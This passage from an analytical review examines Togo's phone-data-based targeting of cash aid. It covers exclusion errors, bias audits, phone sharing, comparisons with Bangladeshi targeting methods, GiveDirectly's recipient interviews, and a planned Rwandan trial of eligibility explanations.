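The White House event led to an academic workshop in 2025, which Kahn helped to organise. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) proposed the workshop in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, taking their examples mainly from cities such as Barcelona, San Antonio and Amsterdam. They concede that there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI, and warn that it can turn into "pseudo-participation".

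In their paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Kahn and Kohli apply the argument about expertise to generative AI. They discuss a framework that nearly 60 specialists developed, without experiential experts, to evaluate the technology's effects on society. They suggest that people in poorer countries might add new categories of harm, such as changes in relationships within a community.

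Kahn and Kohli compare the task to building an aeroplane, where engineers decide whether it is strong enough and passengers decide whether it is comfortable. The comparison makes the problem look easier than it was in Togo, where villagers and specialists were both judging whether a government should have people's phone records. Kahn and Kohli leave open how to settle disagreements between the two groups and who should decide.

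## Errors, exclusion and fairness: interviews, measurements and trials

Ten of the 13 villagers who heard the stories about phone data named ways phone use could misrepresent someone's life. Soka, a 40-year-old woman, said a person may hold mobile money that belongs to somebody else, so account balances "don't tell reality". Kahn and colleagues quote only her example, so readers can't tell what other mistakes people expected.

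### A doubt about measurement

Soka was questioning the use of account balances to measure poverty, which the government in the story can't observe directly. A poor woman who keeps a relative's savings on her phone would look richer than she is and might lose the aid. A machine-learning model can partly allow for this because it learns from a survey how closely balances and poverty go together. If many poor people held other people's money, the model would give balances less weight. It still couldn't distinguish the woman's money from her relative's, so it could still overestimate her wealth.

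The villagers accepted an imaginary scheme on condition that its guesses were right, so their answers don't mean they judged Novissi to be fair. Even a programme that measured poverty perfectly could seem unfair, because it pays one poor household and not the slightly less poor one next door, because people without phones can't apply, or because nobody explains why an applicant got nothing. The story about aid included none of these problems.

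### How often the model was wrong

Aiken and colleagues tested the model on their 2020 survey of 8,915 phone subscribers. The rural budget could cover 29% of people, so they checked how many of the poorest 29% the model would have selected. It would have missed 53% of them, while a lottery would have missed about 70%. Because the number of people selected equaled the number counted as poor, 53% of those selected were also not among the poorest 29%.

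The other options open to the government were worse. Paying people in the poorest prefectures would have missed 61% of the poorest, and paying people in the poorest cantons would have missed 67%. Novissi's original rule about informal occupations would have missed 78%, more than a lottery, because it favoured trades that were not the poorest. The researchers also tested a much simpler use of phone records, treating people who spent little on calls and texts as poor. This missed 68%, so the machine learning did help.

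The usual summary of these results is that phone data cut exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing by area. Both figures are relative reductions. In the rural programme, the exclusion error fell from 67% to 53%, a reduction of 21%. In a simulated programme for the whole country, it fell from 52% to 50%, a reduction of 4%. A simple rule favouring farm workers did slightly better than the phone model in that simulation, with an exclusion error of 48%.

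Togo had no full register of households, but the researchers used the 2018–2019 national survey to simulate one. With a register of people's possessions, the government would have missed 46% of the poorest. With a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from facts such as its housing, schooling and belongings, it would have missed 37%. The phone model missed 50%, which is 9–35% more exclusion errors than these methods. Aiken and colleagues caution that the 37% assumes a freshly calibrated test, and real ones become less accurate with age. Phone models also become less accurate. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, a loss nearly as large as the method's advantage over choosing by area.

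The 53% also depends on an estimate of who was poor. The researchers trained and tested the model against their survey formula, which explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The 53% therefore measures how well phone records reproduced the formula. The national simulation, which used measured consumption, gave a similar result, which is somewhat reassuring.

Aiken and colleagues then audited the model for bias by gender, ethnicity, religion, age and type of household. They compared people's rank in the model with their actual rank in the national survey, to see whether the model made some groups look richer than they were. The model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and the differences between other groups were small. They also compared the share of each group that a method selected with the share that was poor. No method made these shares equal for every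 group, and selecting people by area produced the largest gaps.

The audit is decent evidence that the model did not disadvantage a particular ethnic group. But it covers only 4,171 households that had given a phone number with recent activity, and the survey did not record which member of the household used that number. It can't show what happens to a woman who relies on her husband's phone, or to someone with no phone.

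### People without a phone of their own

In the 2018–2019 survey, 50% of people in rural Togo owned a phone, and 77% of rural households had at least one. Among rural men, 71% owned a phone, compared with 33% of rural women. The programme can therefore be harder for women to use even if its model treats the men and women in its data equally. Ownership had probably risen by the time the rural payments began, and a woman could put her own SIM card in a borrowed phone, so these figures overstate how many women had no way to apply.

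People who had a phone still had to register. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people in the eligible areas tried. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried, 72% succeeded, and registering took four attempts on average. In November and December 2020, 27% of registrations came from numbers with no matching phone records, probably because people had just bought the SIM card or seldom used it. The model could not score these registrations. These barriers overlap, so multiplying the percentages would overstate how many people were excluded, but all of them are in addition to the 53%.

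Even a phone number with plenty of records may be used by more than one person. In *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2022) used operators' records to track SIM cards as people moved them between phones. In October 2020, 22% of cards were used to call or text from more than one SIM slot, and 7% of slots held more than one card. Among people who later registered for Novissi, rural cards were about ten percentage points more likely to be shared than urban ones. Sharing was also more common among people under 30, and phones registered to women were shared more often than those registered to men.

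The true amount of sharing is probably higher, because the records don't show when two people use the same card in the same phone. Moving a card between the two slots of one phone also counts as sharing, but this overcount is smaller.

The researchers also saw a practice that makes Soka's objection more concrete. In households with a single phone, husbands commonly owned it and registered their wives' voter cards, because women received more money. The model then scored the husband's calls to decide on a payment in his wife's name. His phone use may reasonably indicate how poor the household is, but the money arrived on a phone he controlled. For a woman like Meyebinebè, who hid her profits from her husband, that could matter more than the score's accuracy.

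Some of the people the model selected had to wait for their money. The programme could not afford to pay everyone eligible in autumn 2020, and its organisers wanted to measure the effect of the cash, so they drew lots among those who registered in November and December. They began monthly payments to 27,673 people at once and paid the other 21,410 in lump sums between May and August 2021. By January, SIM sharing was about two percentage points higher in the group already receiving money. Under the lottery, two equally poor neighbours who both qualified could be paid months apart. There are good reasons for such a lottery, but it may have looked unfair in a village where nobody had explained it.

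### Surveys, phone records and neighbours

Aid programmes often choose recipients by asking the community who is poorest, but nobody had tested this method against phone data in Togo. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared the two in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly gave about US$300 each to 22,000 households in 2023. They measured consumption in 5,006 households and obtained phone records from those that consented. They also built a proxy means test and brought together 12 to 25 residents in each of 180 neighbourhoods to agree on the poorest fifth.

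The table combines their Bangladeshi results with the Togolese ones and gives the share of the poorest that each method missed. "Poorest" means the bottom 29% in Togo and the bottom 21% in Bangladesh, so each figure is best compared with the lottery's figure in the same column.

| Method | Rural Togo | All of Togo (simulated) | Southern Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | Used as the benchmark | 37% | 48% |
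| Phone records | 53% | 50% | 68% |
| Community selection | Not tested | Not tested | 74% |
| Area | 61–67% | 52–55% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% | 79% |

Phone records did much worse in Bangladesh, perhaps because the study covered a small region where most people were similarly poor. The Bangladeshi figure also includes households without phones, which the researchers ranked last for aid. The Togolese figures exclude people without phones, which makes the phone method look better than it would for the whole population.

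Community selection was only slightly more accurate than a lottery, but the researchers had asked residents to identify the households with the lowest socioeconomic status and then judged their choices by consumption. Residents were more likely to choose widows and widowers. Some of these choices may have been mistakes, and others may reflect hardship that a consumption survey doesn't capture. The phone model favoured households that made few calls and had fewer social ties. Each method defines need differently, and accuracy measured against consumption can't show which definition is fairest.

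Cost also matters, because money spent finding poor people can't go to them. The survey visits for a proxy means test cost about $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and typically $4 elsewhere, while scoring one more phone number costs almost nothing. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimated how much good each method would do as a share of what perfect, free selection would achieve, assuming a dollar is worth more to a poorer household. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% and phone data 45.1%. In Togo, phone data did slightly better than the proxy means test, with 68.1% against 65.7%.

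For Togo, the paper gives a survey cost of $4 per household, but its total of $311,650 for 207,000 households matches the Bangladeshi cost of $1.25 per household plus fixed costs. At $4, the total would have been about $881,000, and phone data would have had a larger advantage. Including people without phones would have reduced that advantage. The broader conclusion, that phone data suits programmes with little money for each household they must screen, seems more reliable than the exact size of the advantage.

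### The unpublished interviews about Novissi

None of these measurements shows how people understood being left out. The 56 interviews about Novissi could help, because they included 23 people who registered but were not paid, as well as 29 recipients and four people who never registered. No results from these interviews appear to be public, and neither Kahn's dissertation nor her manuscript on human intermediaries seems to be available.

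No published account of these interviews therefore covers how people reacted to getting nothing, who helped them apply, or whether the payments caused resentment. Kahn and colleagues also don't report what people said about Novissi in the 2021 phone interviews.

### Recipients in Malawi and Kenya

GiveDirectly has since used phone data elsewhere, and in February and October 2024 it interviewed 67 of its recipients in Malawi and Kenya. It reports that most phone users liked the speed and convenience of the method. Some said that repeated visits from survey staff took time away from their work. Many worried that the method would leave out people who had no phone or couldn't use one well, and some suggested combining phone data with in-person surveys.

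Some recipients preferred selection by phone data to selection by village leaders, which they thought was more likely to be unfair. This suggests that local control is not always more acceptable, although distrusting a leader is different from distrusting a group of neighbours like those in Bangladesh.

Most people worried less about their data reaching an organisation such as the government than about relatives and neighbours learning how poor they were, which matches the Togolese interviews. Almost everyone was comfortable with GiveDirectly seeing their phone data, but some did not trust certain government bodies with it. The lack of concern about the state that Kahn and colleagues found in three Togolese villages may therefore not hold elsewhere.

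This is a charity's report on its own programme, and it gives no counts for words such as "many" and "some". GiveDirectly concedes that people may have approved of it accessing their data because they wanted to join its programmes. All 67 interviewees were recipients, so the interviews leave out the people with the most reason to complain. Kahn and Aiken also contributed to the work, so it is not a fully independent confirmation of the Togo study.

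The interviews revealed a more basic problem, which was that people didn't understand the method. GiveDirectly's original script explained which facts an operator records and said that people who make longer or international calls tend to spend more money. Most recipients needed several long explanations, including young city dwellers who were used to technology. In October 2024 Kahn and a local team in Malawi spent three days trying to improve it:

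- **Day 1.** A staff member used the factual explanation with pictures adapted from the Togo cards. The pictures helped, but the facts remained unclear.
- **Day 2.** The team added examples about local people. Understanding improved a good deal, and the examples alone worked better than the facts alone.
- **Day 3.** The team dropped the pictures, which it can't always use when contacting people remotely in a crisis, and tried a spoken mix of examples and facts. This was shorter and easier to follow.

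The new script uses an example to explain that GiveDirectly might judge John, who buys a little airtime and rarely uses his phone, to be poorer than Mary, who often makes long-distance calls. People are also asked for permission to use six months of their phone records, and told that if they refuse or have no phone, GiveDirectly will judge their need from a home visit alone. This gives them a real choice that Togo's phone subscribers did not have when researchers scored their records before anyone applied.

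The test suggests that examples help, but it was a quick design exercise. GiveDirectly doesn't say how many people took part or how it measured understanding, and the team may have become better at explaining over the three days. Even someone who understood the script perfectly could come away trusting the method too much, because John and Mary are easy to tell apart and the script doesn't mention that the method often misclassifies people. The script explains how to ask about personal data or have it deleted, but not how to challenge a decision.

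### A trial of explanations in Rwanda

A larger experiment could show whether explanations change what people think of a programme. Aiken (2026), in *The impact of eligibility explanations on satisfaction with cash transfer programs*, registered a randomised trial with about 2,000 households in a GiveDirectly programme in Rwanda. The programme takes its recipients from a government list based on a proxy means test and does not use phone data to choose them, so the trial concerns explanations of aid decisions in general.

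The plan assigns 666 households to a control group that receives no explanation and 333 to each of four others:

| | Short explanation | Longer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Phone call** | 333 households | 333 households |
| **Text message** | 333 households | 333 households |

The short explanation states whether a household qualified and that the programme chose the poorest in the community. The longer one adds some of the criteria, such as floor material, the family's education and its cooking fuel. Households that did not qualify also receive explanations, a major advantage over GiveDirectly's earlier interviews. Within about a week, a GiveDirectly employee phones to ask about five outcomes: understanding of the criteria, satisfaction, fairness and accuracy, dignity, and social cohesion. The cohesion questions cover tension between households that did and did not receive money, and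 whether people could rely on each other in hard times.

The trial would come closer than the Togo interviews to measuring whether people think a selection was fair, but its main measure mixes fairness with accuracy. The *Explanations Pre-Analysis Plan* averages answers on whether the process was fair, whether it included people who weren't poor, and whether it left out people who were. As written, the plan gives one point for calling the process fair and one point for saying that it excluded many poor households. Aiken presumably intends to reverse the scores for mistakes before averaging, but this step isn't in the plan. The separate answers would be more informative anyway, because someone may consider a process fair despite its errors, or unfair even though it found the poorest.

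Recipients will probably give favourable answers when the charity's own staff call, particularly if they are still waiting for the second of their two payments. Random assignment keeps much of this bias out of the comparison between explanations, since every group faces the same pressure. Neighbours can still pass explanations on to one another, which could hide a real effect. The trial also reaches only households with a phone number, and village leaders supply the numbers for those that did not qualify.

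Aiken planned to run the trial from 24 June to 31 August 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 29 June, still describes it as in development and contains no results.
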